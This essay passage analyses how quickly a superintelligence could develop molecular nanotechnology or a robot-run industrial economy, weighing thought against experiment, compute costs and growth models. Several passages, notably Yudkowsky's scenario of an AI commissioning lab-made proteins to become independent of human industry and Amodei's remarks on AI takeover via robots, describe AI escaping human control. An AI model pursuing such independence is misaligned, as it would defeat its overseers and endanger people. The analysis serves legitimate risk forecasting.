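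Drexler prefers a route that begins with softer materials. Proteins and DNA can already fold and assemble into designed shapes. Researchers could use these shapes as crude positioning devices, build slightly stiffer devices with them, and continue until they could work with diamond-like solids. Yudkowsky and Soares favor a similar path because ribosomes can mass-produce any specified protein. This would provide huge numbers of devices from the start, which the microscope can't do. Jones doubts that soft machines could ever build hard ones, and a floppy protein in warm water has the positioning problem that stiffness or cold would solve. The carbon experiments provide little evidence about this route because they used neither proteins nor water.

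Predictions about timing have varied widely. When Open Philanthropy asked, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of a small nonprofit in the field, thought a decade might be enough with substantial money and agreement on the route. Moriarty, Jones and the scientist Adam Marblestone expected it to take longer. They all considered it extremely unlikely that sudden progress would surprise anyone following the field closely, unless a large secret project was under way. They were thinking of human researchers, and an AI might shorten the work if it could settle some of the open questions by reasoning. It would still have to start with existing equipment, the most advanced of which, in late 2026, is a microscope that can arrange 18 carbon atoms.

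## How far thought can replace experiment

To get from that microscope to a factory, an AI would have to answer many questions about reactions nobody has tried. It could work out each answer from what people already know, or have somebody do the experiment. More computers can speed up the thinking, but greater intelligence doesn't make a crystal grow faster. How soon a superintelligence could have molecular manufacturing therefore depends on how many of these questions it can answer by thought alone.

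### Why a superintelligence might need few tests

Yudkowsky has long held that building at the molecular scale is mainly a problem of thought. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and learns to predict how proteins fold. It designs proteins that assemble into a crude molecular device, gets ordinary laboratories to make them, and uses the device to build better ones. He thought this might take about a week once the AI could predict folding. In that week the AI would do the equivalent of about 19,000 years of human thinking, and he added that with so much time he might come up with a better way himself.

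Yudkowsky described the same route in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that a capable enough mind with almost any reasonably fast way of influencing the world would not find it hard to become independent of human industry. One of his examples of fast learning was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. But Go is an unusually favorable case because its rules are short and exactly known, so a computer can simulate millions of practice games exactly and at almost no cost. Yudkowsky wrote that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive. An AI would have to succeed by applying what it had learned from other problems.

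The essay also argues that a much smarter mind could learn from less evidence, up to a limit set by information theory. A yes-or-no test is most informative when both answers are equally likely, in which case it rules out half of the possibilities. Picking out one of a million equally likely hypotheses takes about 20 such tests, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A measurement with a thousand equally likely results gives as much information as about ten of these tests, so two such measurements could be enough. Scientists usually need far more data than this minimum, so a better mind has a lot of room to improve on them. But the data have to be relevant to the question. More intelligence won't distinguish between two hypotheses that fit every existing measurement equally well if nobody can calculate which is correct.

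### Ways of saving on tests

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more detailed argument in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the 2025 online supplement to their book. They concede that a civilization thinking a thousand times faster than humanity wouldn't necessarily develop technology a thousand times faster, because it would sometimes have to wait for results. They then list ways to reduce that waiting.

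An AI could start by learning more from existing data. Einstein's theory of gravity explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured long before. Yudkowsky and Soares think careful reasoners could have accepted the theory on that evidence, without waiting for the 1919 eclipse photographs that confirmed it. But Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, observes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too little data to choose between them. He suggests a superintelligence might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The measurement that could decide between Einstein's theory and the old one already existed, whereas nobody has made any measurements of most of the reactions a molecular factory would need.

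An AI could also run many quick tests at once. Suppose a quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time. If the AI runs 25 of them in parallel and goes with the majority, it will be right about 98% of the time, as long as the errors are independent. Repetition won't help if all 25 tests use the same contaminated chemical. The AI could also combine many questions into one complicated experiment and separate the results afterward, which makes sense if it has plenty of computing power but little laboratory time. Neither method helps much when the result of one experiment determines what the next one should be.

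Better instruments can shorten each test. The supplement's example is the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment. This shows that work can go much faster with good equipment, but also that developing that equipment takes time, since the whole project still lasted 13 years. An AI would do much better only if the delay was mainly because nobody had thought of the better methods yet.

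Finally, an AI could skip a test by building something that works whatever the result would have been. As Yudkowsky and Soares tell it, the designers of the GPS satellites included two clocks, one that corrected for Einstein's theory and one that did not. This is easy with one uncertainty, but ten uncertainties with two possibilities each make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Ten switches can cover them all if each uncertainty affects a different part of the machine. If the uncertainties interact, the designer may need close to 1,024 designs.

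Space probes show how far people already go in replacing experiment with thought. Engineers usually can't repair a probe in space, so they work very hard to get the design right and include general-purpose instruments for experiments they think of later. But probes consist largely of parts that engineers have tested on the ground. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process*, a post on an online forum, argues similarly that an experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time because the behavior of every chip on it is well known. Molecular machinery has no catalog of well-understood parts yet, so the post concludes that somebody would have to make and test the parts in good laboratories, however intelligent the designer was.

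### What a computer can calculate

The post's conclusion would not follow if an AI could simulate the parts instead of experimenting on them. Quantum mechanics describes ordinary atoms and molecules extremely well, so predicting how a molecular machine will behave requires no new physics, but the amount of calculation makes it difficult.

An exact calculation has to keep track of every possible arrangement of all the electrons at once. Suppose a computer divides space into a coarse grid with ten points in each of three directions. One electron then has 10³ possible positions, two have 10⁶ possible arrangements, and the 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 10⁸⁴, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A million times more memory would let the computer handle two more electrons.

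Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the overall density of the electrons instead of all their arrangements. Its computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons, while that of more accurate methods often grows with the fourth power or faster. The table shows how computing times grow if a calculation with 100 electrons takes one minute by a cubic method and 100 minutes by a fourth-power method.

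| Electrons | Cubic method | Fourth-power method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

The smallest published design for a molecular arm, with 2,596 atoms, would have about 10,000 outer electrons if all its atoms were carbon. With a million times more computing power, the times in the last row of the table would shrink to one minute and one week. But each calculation covers only one arrangement of the atoms. To follow the arm's movement, a computer has to repeat the calculation for about every femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) of movement, so simulating one microsecond takes a billion repetitions, or 1,900 years at one minute each.

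An AI could use an accurate method just for a few dozen atoms at the tip of the arm, the only place where bonds form and break, and treat the rest as a set of springs. A commenter on the forum post compares this to computer chip design, where engineers simulate a single transistor in detail and then use a much simpler description of it to design a circuit. The commenter also expects that a superintelligence could find better approximations than people have, as people themselves keep finding better ones. This is plausible, though nobody knows how much better the approximations could get.

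The errors in the approximations matter as much as the cost. The rate of a reaction is roughly proportional to

e^(−*E* / *k*_B*T*),

where *E* is the energy barrier that the atoms have to cross and *k*_B*T*, the thermal energy, is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. An error of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier therefore changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 50. Errors of this size are common in density functional theory. They may explain why the Nanofactory Collaboration's simulations disagreed about how reliably its germanium tool would work.

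An AI could deal with such errors by choosing reactions with a wide safety margin. If the right outcome is favored by one electronvolt, an error of 0.1 electronvolts makes no practical difference. Engineers normally cope with ignorance this way. In a passage from *Radical Abundance* quoted in the forum discussion, Drexler points out that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel from the laws of physics. Engineers pull a sample until it breaks, then use the result to design any number of bridges. But requiring wide margins rules out many reactions, and Smalley had already predicted that very few would be reliable.

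### The lesson of AlphaFold

Both sides of this dispute appeal to the history of protein folding. In his reply to the forum post, Yudkowsky said people had told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. He had argued only that it could do so for proteins chosen to be predictable. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program far short of superintelligence, later predicted the shapes of most natural proteins. He thinks anyone who now says molecular machines are too complicated to design is repeating the same mistake.

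The program's success is reasonable evidence against general claims that nature is too complicated to predict. It succeeded without simulating the folding process atom by atom, the calculation that had seemed hopeless. But it learned from a public database of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and it greatly reduced the need for new experiments of a kind already done many thousands of times. No comparable database exists for mechanosynthesis, where the published experiments involve a few hundred attempts at a handful of reactions.

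*Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, lists other limits of AlphaFold 2. The program predicted only one stable shape for each protein, although proteins change shape with conditions such as acidity, and it left out the metals and small molecules that attach to them. Two years later, AlphaFold 3 could predict many of those attachments, so the limits of current programs are a poor guide to the limits of a superintelligence. The dependence on data is a more lasting objection, because AlphaFold 3 also learned from measured structures.

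### Data that nobody has collected

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that AI systems able to do AI research will quickly become superhuman at everything else inside a data center, as many people expect. Reed's argument centers on a lack of data. AI systems seem to get good at what they practice, and for most tasks there is nothing to practice on. The internet holds millions of working computer programs, but for other jobs it mostly holds descriptions and advice rather than the work itself. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary, without any games.

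A common reply is that future AI will need far fewer examples, but Reed answers that this doesn't help if there are none. The AI can't simply simulate them either, because it can't tell whether a simulation is right without checking it against the world. In markets, some of the information doesn't exist until people make choices. Reed concludes that to become superintelligent in most fields, an AI would have to work in the economy, which would be slow and expensive.

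The argument about markets doesn't apply to chemistry, because molecules have no preferences to reveal and the underlying laws are known. An AI can accurately calculate how small groups of atoms behave and use the results as reliable practice data. Reed's point about checking still applies, because a simulated tool tip may have perfect geometry while the real one has an unexpected atom stuck to it, which the AI can discover only with a microscope.

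Reed and Yudkowsky agree that an AI which can't go far beyond its training would be unable to build nanotechnology, but they disagree about whether AI will be able to go that far. A superintelligence can by definition, at least in cognitive work, so Reed's argument is mostly about how such an AI would come to exist. If Reed is right, the AI will have done a lot of work in the real world by the time it becomes superintelligent, and it may own or control some of the equipment it used.

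### What faster thinking does to a project's length

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much a project gains when only part of it speeds up. Let *f* be the share of the time that goes into waiting for physical processes, and let *s* be the factor by which the thinking speeds up. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

If half of a project's time is spent waiting and the thinking becomes 10,000 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.00005), or just under 2. A ten-year project would take five years and about four hours. Thinking a million times faster would shorten it by only about four more hours.

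This calculation treats the waiting as fixed, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it is. If intelligence also divides the waiting time by a factor *k*, the formula becomes

1 / (*f*/*k* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

Waiting time is the number of rounds of experiments that must be done in sequence, multiplied by the length of each round. Suppose the five years of waiting consist of 20 rounds of three months each.

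| What the AI changes | Thinking | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (human team) | 5 years | 20 × 3 months | 10 years |
| Thinks 10,000 times faster | 4 hours | 20 × 3 months | 5 years |
| Also plans better and needs only 4 rounds | 4 hours | 4 × 3 months | 1 year |
| Also has instruments that finish a round in 2 weeks | 4 hours | 4 × 2 weeks | 8 weeks |

Shortening the waits saves far more time here than thinking faster. The last row assumes that the faster instruments already exist. If they take six months to build, the total is about eight months. If they take two years, the AI should use the old ones. And if even one test can't be shortened, such as a one-year trial of how a material ages, the project will take at least a year no matter how much time the AI saves elsewhere.

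*Contra EY* tries to estimate from history how much of the delay in real projects is unavoidable waiting. Famous examples of fast engineering improved on existing technology, such as the P-80 jet, which Lockheed designed and built in 143 days during the Second World War. New kinds of technology took much longer. The Wright brothers worked for four years on their first successful airplane, and 36 years passed between the first synthesis of messenger RNA in 1984 and the first mass-produced vaccine based on it. The author expects that an AI would need at least 30 years before robots could replace the people in its supply chains.

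These figures measure how long people took, which includes years when nobody had the right idea or would pay for it. Amodei gives mRNA vaccines as an example of promising research that other scientists were slow to support. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. If people were waiting for an idea, a superintelligence could have ended the wait at once. The historical record therefore can't support a minimum of 30 years, although it shows that the first version of a new machine seldom works well.

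### Amodei's five limits

Amodei treats the question more systematically in his essay. He asks how much extra intelligence adds when something else is scarce, just as economists ask how much an extra worker adds when a company is short of machines. He names five factors that can limit what intelligence adds.

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
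- Data may be missing, as in particle physics.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead, even for a very powerful AI.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out some shortcuts.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how densely computers can pack their calculations.

All of these factors except physical laws can become less limiting over time. For example, an AI might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals. Amodei thinks the factors would severely slow an AI at first, but that it would gradually find ways around most of them. He also thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or method of measurement. In his view, a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

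As Reed notes, Amodei expects 50 to 100 years' worth of biological progress in a decade. By Amdahl's law, a speedup of five to ten times means that 10% to 20% of the original time would still be spent waiting, even if thinking took no time. The estimate is a guess by one well-informed person with a company to promote. It is useful because it falls between the two extremes he rejects, a transformation within days and hardly any change.

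In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader objected that Amodei's essay describes AI at about the level of the best humans, only faster and more numerous, and gives no reason why progress would stop there. Amodei writes in a footnote to the essay that AI will keep getting smarter, but the extra intelligence will have less and less effect as other factors become the limit. This is reasonable if those limits stay fixed, but Amodei himself says they loosen, so a much smarter AI might loosen them sooner.

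In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeats that the response time of the physical world may slow a powerful AI, but he gives this limit less weight than before. When discussing whether such an AI could take over the world, he points out that it could use existing robots and self-driving cars and speed up robotics research. Robots would also help with experiments, since many laboratory delays come from people having to move samples, order supplies and sleep.

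A cancer drug trial has to show that patients do better, which can take years. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that better predictions won't remove this step, partly because AI systems for drug development learn mostly from cells and animals and have too little human data. By contrast, a molecular tool forms its bond, or fails to, in a tiny fraction of a second. The slow parts are synthesizing the tool, preparing the surface and taking the image, which more and better equipment can speed up. Forecasts based on medicine may therefore be too pessimistic for mechanosynthesis, except when the test is how long a finished factory lasts.

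### Mathematics and proteins

By late 2026, AI had solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check it line by line if the author writes it in a formal language such as Lean. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits such automatic checking with removing a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science, and predicts that formal fields will speed up before others. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where an AI can generate and check huge numbers of candidates for almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer.

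The proofs are good evidence that AI can make very rapid progress where thinking is the only obstacle, but they don't show how much of engineering is like that. Protein design is a better test because designing a protein is hard and the design still has to be checked by experiment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, 2026), GPT-6.2 used the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins to design small proteins to bind them. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound their target, with at least one success for each target. RFdiffusion, a specialized design program,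 reached 19% in its original paper, but the two rates aren't strictly comparable because the targets and tests differed.

The models did much better when they modified existing antibodies. In a second experiment they redesigned the loops that six small antibodies use to bind their targets, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound. For fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 redesigned versions (66%) still bound. An AI can therefore predict the effect of a change to a working protein more reliably than it can create a binding protein from scratch, but an AI designing a molecular factory would initially have very few working parts to copy.

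About 90% of the new designs failed, so this AI clearly needed experiments, but a 10.9% success rate is high enough to make them quick. If each design succeeds independently at that rate, testing 26 at once gives about a 95% chance that at least one will bind. For a device that needs five different new proteins, making one design for each and assembling them untested gives a 0.109⁵ chance that all five bind, or about 1 in 65,000. Testing 40 designs for each protein, 200 in total, raises the chance of finding all five to about 95% and takes only one round of laboratory work. A modest amount of parallel testing can therefore largely make up for the AI's inability to predict which designs will work. However, the five proteins would still have to fit and work together, and binding to a target is much simpler than guiding a reaction or moving like a machine.

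Computer tests of protein designs can't yet replace laboratory tests. On MotifBench, a computer benchmark for building proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. Nobody had confirmed that advantage in a laboratory when OpenAI published the results. OpenAI had already warned, in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value because better scores may not mean better proteins.

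### A growing pile of untested ideas

If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, scientists should have more ideas than they can test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report signs of this from a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. On average, the researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages.

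Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports from the same study that AI helps less at the laboratory bench. This matches how scientists use it. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Even so, 98% of those who answered its survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

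The survey supports the simple version of Amdahl's law, in which the waiting time stays the same. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because a scientist who uses AI to write papers faster does not shorten the experiments. Yudkowsky, Soares and Amodei all have in mind an AI that redesigns the experiments and the instruments. There are early signs of this. In December 2025, Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* reported a demonstration by OpenAI that could lead to a larger role for AI in experiments. It also noted that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on laboratory work. A backlog also depends partly on money, because if the untested ideas are good enough, somebody will have a reason to pay for more laboratories.

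### The estimate nobody has made

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI argues that people have studied at length how capable AI might become, but hardly at all how difficult particular technologies would be for it to develop. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, for example, expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI could improve that quickly once it does all AI research, but says that how long a technology takes also depends on how hard it is to develop.

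Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose one technology, define it exactly, and state their assumptions about the AI workforce, such as how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control. The researchers would then estimate how long that workforce would need. Existing studies of how a future technology might work, including Drexler's, rarely specify who would do the work. Epoch AI could name only one public analysis of the kind it wants, Damon Binder's, on how fast an economy with plenty of robots could expand its solar power.

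Epoch AI argues that people can estimate what a superintelligence could build even if they cannot model a mind much smarter than their own. If a billion AIs at the level of the best human experts could build molecular machinery within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. If those AIs probably could not, the estimate at least shows which step is too hard for them, leaving people to argue about whether greater intelligence would help with it.

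Epoch AI also defends forecasts from engineering principles by citing past successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fueled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples because they worked out. The examples also support only part of the proposal, since Tsiolkovsky's equation showed that a rocket could reach space but could not be used to predict how many engines would explode during development.

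It is not known how many successive rounds of experiments molecular manufacturing would require, or how long each round would take. If the route from today's microscope to a working factory took 200 rounds of a week each, the experiments alone would take almost four years. With 20 rounds of a day each, they would take less than three weeks.

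## Growth through ordinary factories and robots

Ordinary factories already make steel, motors and computer chips without placing individual atoms. If AI-controlled robots did all the work in these factories, including building more robots and factories, an AI in charge of them could gain enormous physical capacity without molecular manufacturing. How well this would substitute for molecular manufacturing depends on how fast the industry could grow and whether people would let it grow.

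### From directed workers to tiny machines

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, divides this growth into three stages: people working under AI direction, factories run entirely by robots, and nanotechnology.

At first, people would do the manual work while an AI watched through cameras and microphones and told each person what to do next. Forethought guesses that this would double the average worker's output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better organization might triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. The number of manual workers might also double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. Together, these changes would multiply output by 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which Forethought rounds to about ten.

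This figure may be too high. Top firms probably owe part of their lead to better workers, so the first two factors overlap. Twice as many workers also can't produce twice as much without more machines. If the three factors were 1.5, 2 and 1.5, output would rise only 4.5-fold. Still, this stage needs hardly any new equipment, so it could begin soon after the AI arrived, as long as people agreed to follow its directions.

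Robots would then take over the manual work. No robot would have to copy itself alone, because a network of factories could make all the parts. Forethought estimates the doubling time in two ways. In the first, US manufacturing each year produces goods worth about half of its physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce enough to double that capital. Working day and night under better management might cut that to a year or less. In the second, a $100,000 humanoid robot does $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. The need to build new factories quickly would lengthen this to one or two years, and saving on human office work would shorten it again to about one.

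Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, the first three would take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years.

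In the last stage, very small machines would build things, since small objects are usually quicker to make. Forethought uses animals to estimate the fastest possible doubling time. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that complicated machinery can copy itself this fast, but they live on food that other organisms made, and they can't produce steel or computer chips.

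### What industries buy from each other

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), studies the robot stage using much better data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. Aluminum smelters, for example, buy electricity and ore. Companion tables record each industry's equipment and buildings. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described this way can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

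An economy with only two industries shows how the calculation works. Suppose a machine can either make ten tons of steel a year or turn ten tons of steel into two new machines. If 50 machines make steel and 50 build machines, the first group produces 500 tons and the second uses all of it to build 100 machines, so the stock doubles in a year. No other split of the 100 machines does better. For example, 60 builders would have only enough steel for 80 new machines, and 40 builders could make only 80 even with steel to spare.

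Binder did this calculation for about 400 US industries, using tables from 2017 and replacing every worker with robots and computers. The cost of the robots makes little difference, because a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. In the model, the whole economy doubles about once a year using only 2017 methods. Doubling takes decades today, mainly because there is no point in building factories that nobody can staff, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

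*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first of four posts with the full calculation, allows for costlier mining and for delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The doubling time is then nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. If people also consume a plausible share of the output, it rises to 1.2–2.2 years.

These figures may be too cautious because they assume the production methods of 2017, which companies chose to save on expensive human labor. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton, which would be a good tradeoff if robots were cheap. Robots also don't need offices, and equipment needn't last 30 years in an economy that will soon outgrow it. With changes like these, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

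All this growth comes from automating physical work. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it by itself. The economy could therefore grow much more slowly with a superintelligence that only did research than with one that also ran the factories.

### The slow first doubling

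An economy can grow at its maximum rate only if its industries are the right sizes relative to each other, and today's industries are not. In the two-industry example, suppose that 90 of the 100 machines can only make steel. The other ten build 20 machines in the first year. If all the new machines are used to build more machines, the total rises to 120 after one year and 180 after two. The industries are then balanced, and the total doubles to 360 in the third year, compared with 800 if the economy had been balanced from the start.

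The US economy produces a lot of consumer goods and services but relatively little machinery and metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models how this mix would change, industry by industry, while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. It uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. In the model, energy production takes about four years to double and then about two more to double again.

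The table compares three of its scenarios with an economy that doubles every year from the start. The last column assumes that later doublings take as long as the last one calculated.

| Scenario | Years to 2× | Years to 4× | Years to 8× | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year from the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1,024× |
| Factories run around the clock, with no building delays | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | about 200× |
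| Factories keep today's hours, with no building delays | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 | about 23× |
| Factories run around the clock, with half-year delays and half of output consumed | 4.3 | 6.6 | about 8.9 | about 11× |

Ten years of annual doubling would make the economy about a thousand times larger, but starting from today's industries, it would more likely grow 11- to 200-fold in the first decade. By comparison, an economy that grows 3% a year, roughly the recent world average, is only 34% larger after ten years. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting the new goods and services that cheap production would allow.

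Starting with a smaller investment would delay this growth, but not in proportion. In a simpler model, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* assumes that investors put a fixed share of the economy's output into a separate, fully automated sector. If they invest 13%, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve years, because the automated sector reinvests everything it makes. An AI or a company wouldn't need to control much of the economy at first if it could wait and nobody interfered.

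### How fast energy can pay for itself

Making energy equipment takes energy, which limits growth however cheap everything else becomes. The energy payback time of a solar panel is the time it needs to yield as much energy as went into making it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. If all the panels put all their energy into making more panels, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 10/100 = 0.1 per day and doubles in

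ln 2 / 0.1 ≈ 6.9 days.

This is shorter than the payback time because the new panels help to make further panels before the old ones have paid for themselves. It is also a best case, since it leaves no energy for anything else and assumes that a panel starts working as soon as the energy for it has been spent. If there is a delay of *L* days, the growth rate *g* is the solution of

*g* = 0.1 × e^(−*gL*).

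The stock doubles in about 12 days with a ten-day delay and in about 20 days with a 30-day delay. Better panels help less when the delay is longer. With the 30-day delay, halving the payback time to five days only cuts the doubling time from about 20 days to about 14.5.

A large solar farm now takes about a year to generate the energy used to build it, partly because its panels have to survive outdoors for decades. Binder calculates that, at today's production costs, a fully automated economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double in size. Panels made of thin plastic film and designed to last a single year would generate the energy used to make them much faster. In theory, a system of such panels with batteries and 1,000 kilometers of power lines could generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Including the energy and time needed to build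 the factories, the system would double in about 16 days. Nobody has built such a system, and some of its parts, such as a catalyst in the batteries, have worked for only hundreds of hours in tests. Robots and computer chips also have longer supply chains than panels, and their production might not keep up.

Land would eventually limit growth too. A good solar panel in a sunny place delivers about 40 watts per square meter, averaged over day and night. At that rate, covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 terawatts, some 330 times the 18 terawatts the world uses now. An economy powered by sunlight on land would therefore run out of land after about eight doublings, unless it produced more with each unit of energy. Nuclear power or panels at sea could let it grow further.

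### Whether the growth would happen

These calculations start from an economy in which robots can already do every job. Grilo's comment on the series, in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), says that they show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This is a fair description. In 2023, Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. The accompanying paper, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year and warned that the forecasts extend economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. AI has advanced a great deal in the three years since that estimate, but the warning still applies because nobody has ever run a whole economy without workers.

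Robots do only a small part of the world's physical work today. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number of industrial robots rose by 9% in 2025. At that rate, the number doubles in about eight years. The federation expects factories to install 806,000 robots in 2029, whereas in Binder's model there are tens of millions of robots within a few years of full automation.

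Binder thinks robots mainly lack a mind to control them. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so a machine can do skilled work when something competent controls it. These examples don't show that a cheap robot could work quickly for years without breaking down. If Binder is right, though, a superintelligence would remove the main obstacle, and the shortage of robots could be fixed with time and money.

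A few jobs that robots can't do might still limit growth. The economists Jones and Tonetti call such jobs "weak links", because total output depends on the tasks that improve most slowly. Binder replies that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, since everyone whose job disappears can move to the remaining task. If production doubles every year, that leaves a little over four years to automate the last task. If people have to do one task in three, production can only triple before it needs more workers.

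Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggested that computer chips would limit growth, because chip factories are extremely complex and take a long time to build. Binder answered that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, though he said he hadn't investigated the question in detail. Even a small part could limit growth, since robots can't run without the chips that control them. But because chips are such a small part, the economy could afford to spend far more on them, which would help if money were enough to speed up production.

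Mining would become harder but probably wouldn't stop the first few doublings. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of equipment would take about as much copper as people have ever mined. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that mining copper for an economy ten times today's size would take about 3.3 times as much equipment per ton. The extra equipment would have little effect on overall growth because mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses. In much poorer ores, however, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it would take perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Growth of a hundredfold or more would therefore depend on substitutes and recycling.

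### Permits, voters and competitors

Land and permits could slow growth more than any shortage of metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* assumes that advanced AI eliminates all regulatory delays, and leaves out order backlogs for equipment such as transformers. According to the equation for delays, an economy that would otherwise double every year takes two years to double if each investment has to wait two years before it produces anything, and about three years if the wait is five. Slow permits would therefore reduce the growth rate without ending growth, but a refusal could stop a project altogether.

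American voters have recently rejected many projects to build data centers, which house the computers AI runs on. On November 3, 2026, towns and counties in ten states voted on 41 measures about data centers. Voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Four communities in Ohio banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned data centers outright. People worried about noise and about how much electricity, water and land the buildings use. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

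Automated factories would raise most of the same complaints, and an economy that doubled every year would need sites for as many new factories each year as it already had. But the votes were local, and a company that can't build in one town can look for another. Ohio already has more than 200 operating data centers. The votes are good evidence that people will resist rapid building near their homes, but much weaker evidence that a whole country would prevent it.

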